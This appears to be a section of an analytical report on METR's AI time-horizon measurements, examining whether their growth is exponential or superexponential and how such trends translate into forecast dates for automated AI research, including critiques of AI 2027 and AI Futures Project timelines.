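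Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could do everything human experts can, with at least 50% success at any task length, would by definition have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must become superexponential at some point before then, though this may not have started yet. ryan_greenblatt thinks the effect will probably stay small until AI can do one-month tasks with 80% reliability. The reasoning is that people who can handle a project of a few months can also handle one of a few years, while the skills for a day's or a week's work aren't enough for either, and that AI will probably reach that kind of generality later than people do.

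### What METR compared in 2025

Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons of their 12 frontier models. The exponential fit was very good, with an R² of at least 0.96, and the other two were poor.

A hyperbola is an especially steep form of superexponential growth. Its simplest form is h = A/(T − t), so the horizon doubles each time the months remaining until date T halve. A curve of this form through GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes would put the frontier at about six seconds in March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was already about five minutes. Milder superexponential curves might still fit. Kwa and colleagues considered one, a double exponential, but it can never fit worse than an ordinary exponential, which it includes as a special case. With 12 models, they expected extra parameters to fit noise.

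METR did not fit a levelling-off curve because it had seen no sign of levelling off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and METR warns that small differences in the data could then produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Under the formula, the horizon h at any date equals the value the early exponential would have given, multiplied by 1 − h/K, where K is the ceiling. When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, it is 0.15 of a doubling below that exponential. At a quarter of the ceiling, the gap is 0.4 of a doubling, which is about how far individual models stray from the trend line. A frontier horizon of 27 hours could therefore be two doublings below a permanent ceiling without the chart showing an obvious bend.

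### The speed-up since 2024

The 2025 paper already contained some signs of faster recent growth. Before METR had the very short SWAA tasks, it could measure only models from 2023 onwards. In that data, horizons doubled about every six months from 2023 to 2025, but about every three months among 2024 models alone. METR extended the record back to GPT-2 partly because extrapolations from such a short series would not have been robust.

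According to the online post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first suggestion of a faster trend, with a doubling every three to five months, was based on six models. Including o3 made it seven, and Kwa and colleagues still had low confidence in the trend. They also found that o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would usually put it (p = 0.006). But if each of 12 models had a 0.6% chance of straying that far, there would be a 7% chance that at least one did, and one high point can't show that the slope has changed.

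By January 2026 there were more models. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1, about half the long-run figure. It gave no interval for either estimate.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that the year's faster growth was also consistent with a one-time jump at o3 followed by growth at roughly the historical rate. This fits the results on the TH1 suite, where horizons grew at a pace of one doubling about every 200 days between o3 in April and GPT-5 in August.

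Later models made it less plausible that the bump was the whole explanation. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 2 hours to 12, doubling every 115 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is closer to the 7 hours 38 minutes that Barry obtained after correcting for errors in the human times, the doubling time is about 155 days, still shorter than the historical one.

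The 80% horizons show less of a speed-up than the 50% horizons. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons* saw near-stagnation after GPT-4, a steep rise as reinforcement learning grew, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. *METR Time Horizons* treats the split between the 50% and 80% trends as a major break because they had previously moved together. Failures on easy tasks may instead have distorted the newest models' success curves. Barry's alternative curves mostly bring the two horizons closer together, so the true pace after o3 probably lies between the two trends.

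### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Analysts have dated the change of pace differently. METR's comparison starts at the beginning of 2024. Moss saw a kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, but would have tried a break around OpenAI's o1, released later that year. The bump ryan_greenblatt described came with o3 in April 2025. These choices are all reasonable, but the analysts made them after looking at the chart.

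Random scatter will make some stretches of a steady trend look steeper than others. Someone who picks the steepest stretch and then applies an ordinary significance test will find a "break" too often, because the test is valid only if the date was fixed in advance. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, one for each candidate date, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates use mostly the same models, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

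The evidence for a break would be weak even if its date were fixed in advance. Suppose six models come out in the 18 months before the break and six in the 18 months after it, with the usual scatter of 0.4 doublings, and the doubling time drops from seven months to four. The slope rises by 0.11 doublings per month, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.19. That interval barely excludes zero, even without a correction for searching for the date.

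A fair test would simulate thousands of series with a constant growth rate, using the real release dates, realistic scatter and correlated deviations for models from the same company. The analyst would then look for the most convincing break in each series, just as people did with the real chart. The real break is convincing only if few of the simulated series produce one as strong. The comparison should also include a one-time jump, since a jump and a change of slope lead to very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues left a formal change-point test to future work.

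A simpler safeguard is to propose the faster rate and then test it on new models as they appear. In its January 2026 note, METR reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have grown 2.4-fold, and at one doubling every three to five months, 3.5-fold to 8-fold. This growth is better evidence for the faster rate than a re-reading of the 2024 data, though o3's unusually large step accounts for part of it.

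The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, also sped up at about the same time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Some lasting speed-up relative to 2019–2023 therefore seems likely, but when it began and how large it was are much less certain.

### Moss's comparison of trajectories

Moss fitted four curves of ability over time to the TH1.1 results: a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially; a quadratic; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve, which levels off.

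To compare them, Moss estimated how well each would predict a result left out of the fit. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities each gave to the actual outcomes, so higher is better. Over thousands of results, the four totals differed by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. When Moss added AI models going back to 2019, the scores differed by at most three points.

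This test is easy for a growth curve to pass. If one GPT-5 result is left out, the fit still includes GPT-5's other results and those of models from around the same time, which are enough to estimate its ability whatever the curve's long-run shape. Predicting the newest models' results from only the older models would be a harder test, but it would have few models to predict, so it might not distinguish between the curves either.

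The forecasts for 50% horizons differ far more than the fits:

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
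| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon 10 months apart and a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Getting from the first horizon to the second takes between ten and eleven doublings, which average 4.3 months each on the linear curve and 2.4 months on the quadratic. The interval around any single date doesn't include this difference between the curves, because it is calculated as if one curve were correct.

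Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The estimated date hardly changed from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power-law fit suggested growth at least as fast as exponential. Kwa replied that the best fits to the full record since 2019 would probably be the linear curve and a power law that bends slightly upwards.

### When the scale produces the acceleration

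The way the horizon converts ability into hours can also make growth look faster. Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes may be one example, because a steadily improving AI would cross it quickly. The frontier rose from a few minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to half an hour around the end of 2024, so the apparent speed-up began within that stretch. But the stretch probably explains little of the speed-up on METR's own chart, because Fithian's ability scores gave almost the same chart and growth stayed fast after the frontier passed 30 minutes.

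The definition of success has a larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's fixed 50% success rate with people's own success rates. It finds stronger evidence of superexponential growth on this human-relative scale than on METR's, where the evidence is still weak.

This follows from the formula for the success curve. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and about a fifth of the time on 12-hour tasks, which corresponds to a slope of two thirds. For an AI with a slope of 1, each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies by eight the task length at which it falls behind people. An AI with Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6 and 12-hour horizon never falls behind people on long tasks, so its human-relative horizon is already infinite. This result mostly reflects the human baseline, since many baseliners gave up early.

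The biases that Barry examined at the top of the suite can also make exponential growth look superexponential.

### What the November 2026 measurements add

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which almost exactly matches the doubling time since 2024 on TH1. This agreement fits two exponentials with a break better than it fits the other shapes.

The 27-hour horizon is harder to interpret. If horizons had grown from o3's 110 minutes at the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days, they would have reached about 13 hours by November 2026. With a doubling every 110 days, they would have reached about 72 hours. The measured figure lies between the two and implies an average doubling time of 150 days. It probably understates growth since o3, because METR measured it on the harder TH2 tasks. It is therefore evidence against a return to the 210-day rate, but it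 can't confirm the 110-day rate.

Strongly superexponential growth should have shown up by now. Suppose the doubling time was 3.6 months at the start of 2025, the midpoint of the 2024–2025 data, and the November figure describes mid-2026, 18 months later. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to 1.8 months, far below METR's 3.6. With a 5% reduction, it would have fallen to 2.7 months. That is close enough to 3.6 that ordinary errors in the two rates could explain the difference, so mild superexponential growth remains possible.

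There is no evidence that growth is levelling off on tasks with checkable answers. METR's open-ended tasks gave weak results but no time-horizon estimates, so they can't show whether progress on judgement is slow, fast or stalled. Naam found slower growth on OpenAI's internal work, which is a reason for caution here.

### Reinforcement learning or AI doing the research

One explanation for the speed-up is that developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues thought the faster growth could continue or could be a one-time boost from the easiest gains. *METR Time Horizons* explains why the boost might be temporary. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs little while it uses 1% of a company's computing budget, but requires a much bigger budget once it uses a large share. The author expected growth to slow in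 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Two years of faster growth would still have left horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

The expected slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026. But the uneven progress fits this explanation, because METR found rapid gains on the kinds of task that best suit reinforcement learning.

The other main explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. This speed-up can't explain the change in 2024, when AI did little of that research, but it could keep growth fast or make it faster. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have.

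The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's main finding was that Anthropic's progress on an internal version of the Epoch index was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

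Claude models' horizons are weak evidence for the same conclusion. They doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and about every two and a half months from Opus 4.5 to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The second rate depends on a measurement of 17.4 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

AI makes growth superexponential only if its contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress now requires making researchers about ten times as productive, because computing power also limits progress and each new idea is harder to find than the last. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

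Cotra thinks the process could compound very quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure, arguing that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already cancels the benefit of more research labour, but that the shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson also thinks some of the recent progress happened because reinforcement learning made AI easier to improve, so both explanations can be partly right.

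These growth paths diverge sharply over the next year. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach about 90 hours by November 2027 if the doubling time returned to seven months, about 270 hours if it held steady at 3.6 months, and about 2,700 hours if it averaged 1.8 months. Telling the last two paths apart would require tasks that take a person several hundred hours.

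## From the trend to a date for automated AI research

Turning the trend into a date takes three numbers: the frontier horizon today, the doubling time and the required horizon. If growth is exponential,

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Starting from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, the formula gives these dates:

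| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months (January 2027) | 4 months (March 2027) |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (October 2028) | 43 months (July 2030) |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months (September 2029) | 67 months (June 2032) |

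Nobody has measured which of these targets corresponds to automated AI research. A working month might be enough if people can split the research into month-long projects and check each one. If good research depends on what someone learns from working on the same problem for several years, the required horizon could be a working year or much more.

The forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2/β doublings to the forecast, where β is the slope of the success curve. At the current rate, that is two doublings (7 months) for a slope of 1 and 3.3 doublings (12 months) for a slope of 0.6.

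### Which input matters most

An error in the current horizon shifts every date in the table by the same amount. At the fast rate, halving the horizon delays the dates by 3.6 months, and the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered for the human times would move them by 4.3 months in either direction. If the newest horizon were as uncertain as the estimate Cotra quoted for Opus 4.6, the dates could be 4 months later or 9 months earlier.

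An error in the doubling time recurs at every doubling, so it shifts the forecast dates for longer time horizons more. If the doubling time is 10% too short, the forecast date for a time horizon of one working month is one month too early, and the date for ten working years is more than three months too early.

To compare the two inputs, suppose the current horizon could be anywhere from 13.5 to 54 hours and the doubling time anywhere from 3 to 5 months. Varying one while holding the other at its central value (27 hours or 3.6 months) gives ranges of dates this wide:

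| Required horizon | Range from the current horizon | Range from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 7 months | 5 months |
| Working year | 7 months | 12 months |
| Ten working years | 7 months | 19 months |

The two ranges are equally wide for a target of about 330 hours, or two working months. Uncertainty in the current horizon matters more for shorter targets, and uncertainty in the doubling time matters more for longer ones.

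Disagreement about the required horizon can outweigh both. Moving the target from one working month to ten working years adds 6.9 doublings, which take 25 months at the fast rate and 48 months at the slow one.

Errors in the current horizon and the doubling time also tend to compound. The newest model is at the end of the trend line, so overestimating its horizon makes the line too steep as well as the starting point for the forecast too high. Suppose ten models came out at even intervals over two years, the apparent doubling time is 3.6 months, and the last model's horizon is half as long as measured. Correcting that horizon lengthens the doubling time to 3.9 months. The forecast date for reaching a horizon of one working year then becomes 5.7 months later, compared with 3.6 months later if only the starting point changed.

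### Two published extrapolations

Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI time horizons would reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They based this range on a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The fit hardly changed when they varied the regularization, the weighting of tasks or the regression method.

They also wrote that even if all their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend implied that within a decade agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Under the formula, an error that large moves the date by only 1.9 years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of 207 days each.

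Kwa and colleagues called the extrapolation naive because real work may differ from their tasks and the trend may change. The trend has since sped up. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours, the current doubling time gives a date almost a year before their range begins. Even the old doubling time of seven months gives June 2028, at the start of their range.

A more recent extrapolation comes from research on whether companies will stop buying software and build their own. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted straight lines to the logarithms of METR's TH1.1 horizons, leaving out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. One fit starts in 2023 and the other in 2019. They then redrew the models at random 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and recorded when it reached each target:

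| Target | Fit since 2023 | Fit since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

When the trend since 2023 is refitted to resampled sets of models, the middle 90% of the dates for reaching a time horizon of one working month at 50% success fall between April 2027 and February 2028. This range greatly understates the uncertainty about the date. The trend since 2019 gives a date nine months after the range ends, so the choice of starting year affects the date more than which models happen to be in the data.

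Malo and colleagues warn that their ranges omit the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. Each redraw treats the published horizons as exact, so the ranges don't reflect how the results would have changed if METR's few long tasks had been easier or harder. Using 10,000 redraws makes the ends of the range precise but adds no information about AI.

They also tested how accurate an earlier forecast would have been. A line fitted only to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 underestimated the horizons of all eight later models they checked. Those horizons were typically 3.6 times as long as predicted, an error of almost two doublings in little more than a year.

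The September 2027 date matches the one calculated above from 27 hours, but partly by coincidence. Malo and colleagues' trend line had already reached about 35 hours by late November 2026, but it doubles more slowly, every 4.2 months, so the higher starting point and the slower growth cancel out.

### The trend line and the next model

The ranges that Malo and colleagues calculated are for the trend line. A forecast for an actual model needs a wider range, because models scatter around the line. If σ is that scatter, in doublings, and x₀ is the future date, the standard errors are

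for the line: σ √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

for one new model: σ √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where n is the number of models and x̄ their average release date. More data shrinks every term except the added 1, which is the new model's own scatter. With ten models over two years and a scatter of 0.4 doublings, the 95% intervals are:

| Time after the last model | Interval for the line | Interval for one new model |
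|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Within a factor of 1.9 | Within a factor of 2.5 |
| 36 months | Within a factor of 3.6 | Within a factor of 4.2 |

The difference matters most in the near term, since uncertainty about the slope takes over later. Both intervals assume that growth stays exponential.

People usually ask when the first AI will reach a given horizon, which is a different question again. That model will probably be above the trend line, so it will tend to reach the horizon before the line does. With a doubling time of four months, a model 0.4 doublings above the line is 1.6 months ahead of it. A simulation can estimate this date directly by generating individual releases, each with its own scatter around the line, and recording the first one to pass the target.

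### Research tasks inside AI companies

All these dates are for tasks like METR's, and horizons for research inside AI companies may be much shorter. Naam compared 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks with the companies' in-house figures for the same models. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the best model available on September 1, 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

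OpenAI's published success rates support a figure of that size. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last two rows below come from placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
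|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but the agreement is only rough because the October figure is extrapolated a long way from tasks of two to eight hours.

The available evidence on Google is about AI's overall effect on research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Both findings are compatible with a short in-house horizon, but they can't confirm that it is nine minutes.

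Naam also argues that the gap is growing. In OpenAI's figures, whether it is growing seems to depend on the success rate used. The implied 80% horizon rose by only 30% in seven months, while the implied 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but within the range of plausible benchmark doubling times. The agents became much better at long tasks and only slightly more reliable on short ones.

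Even these growth rates are uncertain, because OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated. Success rates rose faster than ability if the researchers learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and more slowly if they handed over harder work as their trust grew.

Slower progress on such work would not be surprising. The research group Epoch AI cautioned that the speed-up since 2024 may have been smaller on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

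### How much of the gap is real

The 26.7-hour benchmark horizon in Naam's comparison is converted from a broader index and looks too high. The strongest model METR measured on TH1.1 was released in April 2026 and had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to Malo and colleagues. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would have taken 3.1 doublings in about five months, more than twice the rate METR measured. The 3.1-hour horizon is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

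Some of the remaining gap may come from how well the people being timed knew the code. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, whereas METR's baseliners were new to METR's repository and needed about 80 minutes more than its maintainers on each of four problems. An extra 80 minutes makes a 16-minute task six times as long, but a 2.2-hour task only 1.6 times as long. Familiarity could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% success but little of it at 50%.

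Naam's article also considers the objection that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. METR removes broken tasks from its suites, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon on feasible tasks would then be 33 minutes, twice as long as before, and the 50% horizon would be 3.5 hours.

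Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude produced some of the ratings. The figure suggests rapid change, but it can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of unassisted success.

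In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This sounds very different from a 12-minute horizon, but the two are compatible if the intern often fails. The October curve gives about a one-in-six chance of success on a three-day task.

Averages across a company also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If both kinds of task take people equally long and the success curve has a slope of 1, the time horizon for the checks is 11 times that for the coding. A lab can't automate all of its research until the last essential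 part can be automated.

Together, these objections considerably reduce Naam's ratios but don't eliminate the gap. At 50% success, which requires less extrapolation from the data, METR's 27 hours is still about 12 times OpenAI's implied 2.2 hours.

### How a gap changes the date

If in-house horizons are shorter than METR's by a constant factor g, every target is delayed by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ g. A 12-fold gap adds 13 months at the fast rate. Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps add 18 and 19 months, or about three years if the doubling time is seven months.

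If the gap is widening, the forecaster has to replace the benchmark doubling time with the one for in-house work. The delay then grows with the distance to the target:

| Assumption | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| No gap: 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| Constant gap: 2.2 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 months | 35 months |
| Widening gap: 2.2 hours, doubling every 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |

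In the last case, the gap would grow from 12-fold to about 65-fold by the time in-house work reached a working month.

The choice of growth rate matters far more at 80% success. A 16-minute horizon would reach a working month in 33 months if in-house horizons double every 3.6 months, but would take more than 14 years if the slow growth from March to October continued. A seven-month record with a changing mix of tasks can't support an extrapolation that long, but the difference shows how strongly a forecast for reliable automation depends on the growth rate.

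### Combining the errors

A short simulation can combine the uncertainties:

1. Draw a current horizon from a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 27 hours, with 95% of draws between 13.5 and 54 hours.
2. Draw a doubling time in the same way, with 95% of draws between 3 and 5 months.
3. Draw a gap between METR's tasks and real research, with every multiple from 1 to 41 equally likely on a logarithmic scale.
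4. Multiply the doubling time by log₂(required horizon × gap / current horizon).
5. Repeat 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

The median waiting times and 95% ranges, counted from November 2026, are approximately:

| Required horizon | METR-like tasks (step 3 left out) | Real research, with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | 10 months (6 to 15) | 21 months (9 to 35) |
| Working year | 24 months (18 to 32) | 34 months (22 to 51) |
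| Ten working years | 37 months (28 to 49) | 47 months (33 to 67) |

These ranges are still too narrow in some ways. The recipe draws the current horizon and the doubling time independently, although their errors compound. A better version would take both from the same redraw of METR's tasks. The recipe also keeps the doubling time constant in each run, which leaves out a continuing acceleration, and almost never draws one as long as seven months, which largely leaves out a return to the old trend.

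The required horizon can be uncertain too. If every length from one working month to ten working years is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the required horizon accounts for about half the variance in the date. The gap accounts for 30%, the doubling time for about 17%, and the current horizon for 3%. These shares depend on the ranges chosen. Agreeing on the required horizon would reduce the spread of dates by almost 30%, while measuring the current horizon perfectly would reduce it by less than 2%.

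## Published forecasts and how they have fared

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. It estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company would reach this point when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not include deciding which research to do.

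### Horizon extension in AI 2027

The simpler of their two methods, horizon extension, starts from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and simulates many paths to a required horizon. Each run draws most of its inputs at random:

| Input | Central value (80% range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | METR's trends, weighted by judgement |
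| Required horizon, Lifland | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgement |
| Required horizon, Jurkovic | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings get shorter | Lifland 45%, Jurkovic 40% | Judgement, plus a few data points |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |

All the horizons are in working time. Only the first two rows rely mainly on METR's data. Lifland guessed that the required horizon was six months for real work timed by the best engineers, then guessed that this was equivalent to ten years on METR's tasks with METR's baseliners. The range around the ten-year estimate spans almost 14 doublings.

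Lifland's median date was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2033. After weighing their second method and outside factors such as geopolitics, Lifland settled on a final forecast of 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

If growth was superexponential in a run, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If it was subexponential, which both gave a 10% chance, each took 10% more. With the central values, and leaving out the last row of the table and any help from AI in the research itself, the waiting times from March 2025 are:

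| Growth | To 1.5 months | To 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Subexponential | 71 months | 168 months |

AI reaches Lifland's target horizon three years earlier if growth is superexponential rather than exponential. The disagreement about the required horizon also matters much less, because raising the target from 1.5 months to 10 years adds only 8 months to the superexponential forecast, compared with 28 to the exponential one.

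### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal argued that the shape of the curve produced the early dates almost regardless of the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. If the 80% horizon in March 2025 had been one second instead of the 15 minutes METR measured, AI would reach a ten-year horizon only 5 months later on this superexponential path, compared with 44 months later on the exponential path.

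Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, replied that a forecast has to include effects nobody can measure yet. Their intuition was that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, so some bend in the curve was plausible. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and withdrew one of their arguments for it, which relied on the gap between companies' internal and public AI.

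Lifland responded more directly to the example of a tiny starting horizon, arguing that anyone who shortens the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential. This makes the method more consistent, but the forecaster then has to choose a new probability for each starting horizon, and METR's data provide little basis for choosing it.

Lifland had already revised the method in May 2025, before titotal's article appeared, following suggestions from another reader. In the revised version, superexponential growth began immediately in only 25% of runs and became more likely as horizons lengthened. This change delayed the median by 5 months, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research delayed it by another 13 months. These and some smaller changes shifted the median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the upper end of the range from 2039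 to 2052.

A bug affected the second method, which estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench and then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. The code overstated how much AI would speed up research. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the pace halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times normal, but the code would have made it 3.06 times. They disclosed in December 2025 that the bug had moved the median by about nine months.

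None of these revisions came from a new horizon measurement. They changed the forecast more than most of the measurement errors METR's critics have found would, because the forecast depended more on how AI research responds to automation than on what AI could do in March 2025.

### Replacing horizons as the anchor

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model simulates AI development, with computing power, human researchers and AI itself all contributing to progress. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for software improvements. Its first milestone is the automated coder, reached when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* methods did, largely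 because it predicted less help from AI before that point.

Time horizons had a narrower role than before. The forecaster chose the horizon an automated coder would need, and the simulation converted it into a required amount of effective compute using the relationship between the two. An error in that relationship still affected the forecast date, but a separate part of the simulation determined how quickly effective compute grew. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

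In August the project gave most weight to a different anchor. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists two serious weaknesses of horizons: nobody knows which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree widely about how strongly horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows.

Cotra had explained in March why the required horizon is hard to choose. Debugging one failing test is a one-hour task that can't be split up, because each step depends on the one before. A project of many person-months may be closer to a collection of tasks of a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. The required horizon could therefore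 be anywhere from two working weeks to Lifland's ten years, a difference of eight doublings.

The preferred replacement was coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With those values, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

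The required uplift is less uncertain than the required horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure from the full simulation, delays the date by less than four months. But the current uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon:

| Current uplift | Source | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
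| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR considers its own figures too low. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part in the study, or kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed up the work. The staff survey probably gives figures that are too high. Switching anchors therefore reduces uncertainty about the target but adds uncertainty about the starting point.

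Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for an automated coder whether the anchor was time horizons, uplift or AI companies' revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three and, according to the update, existing views may have biased those choices. The range of possible dates also remained wide. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the simulation gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

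In February 2026, Kwa published another timelines calculation, estimating when AI will have taken over nearly all AI research and development. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between independently built forecasts.

### The November 2026 update

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. The group also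 gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

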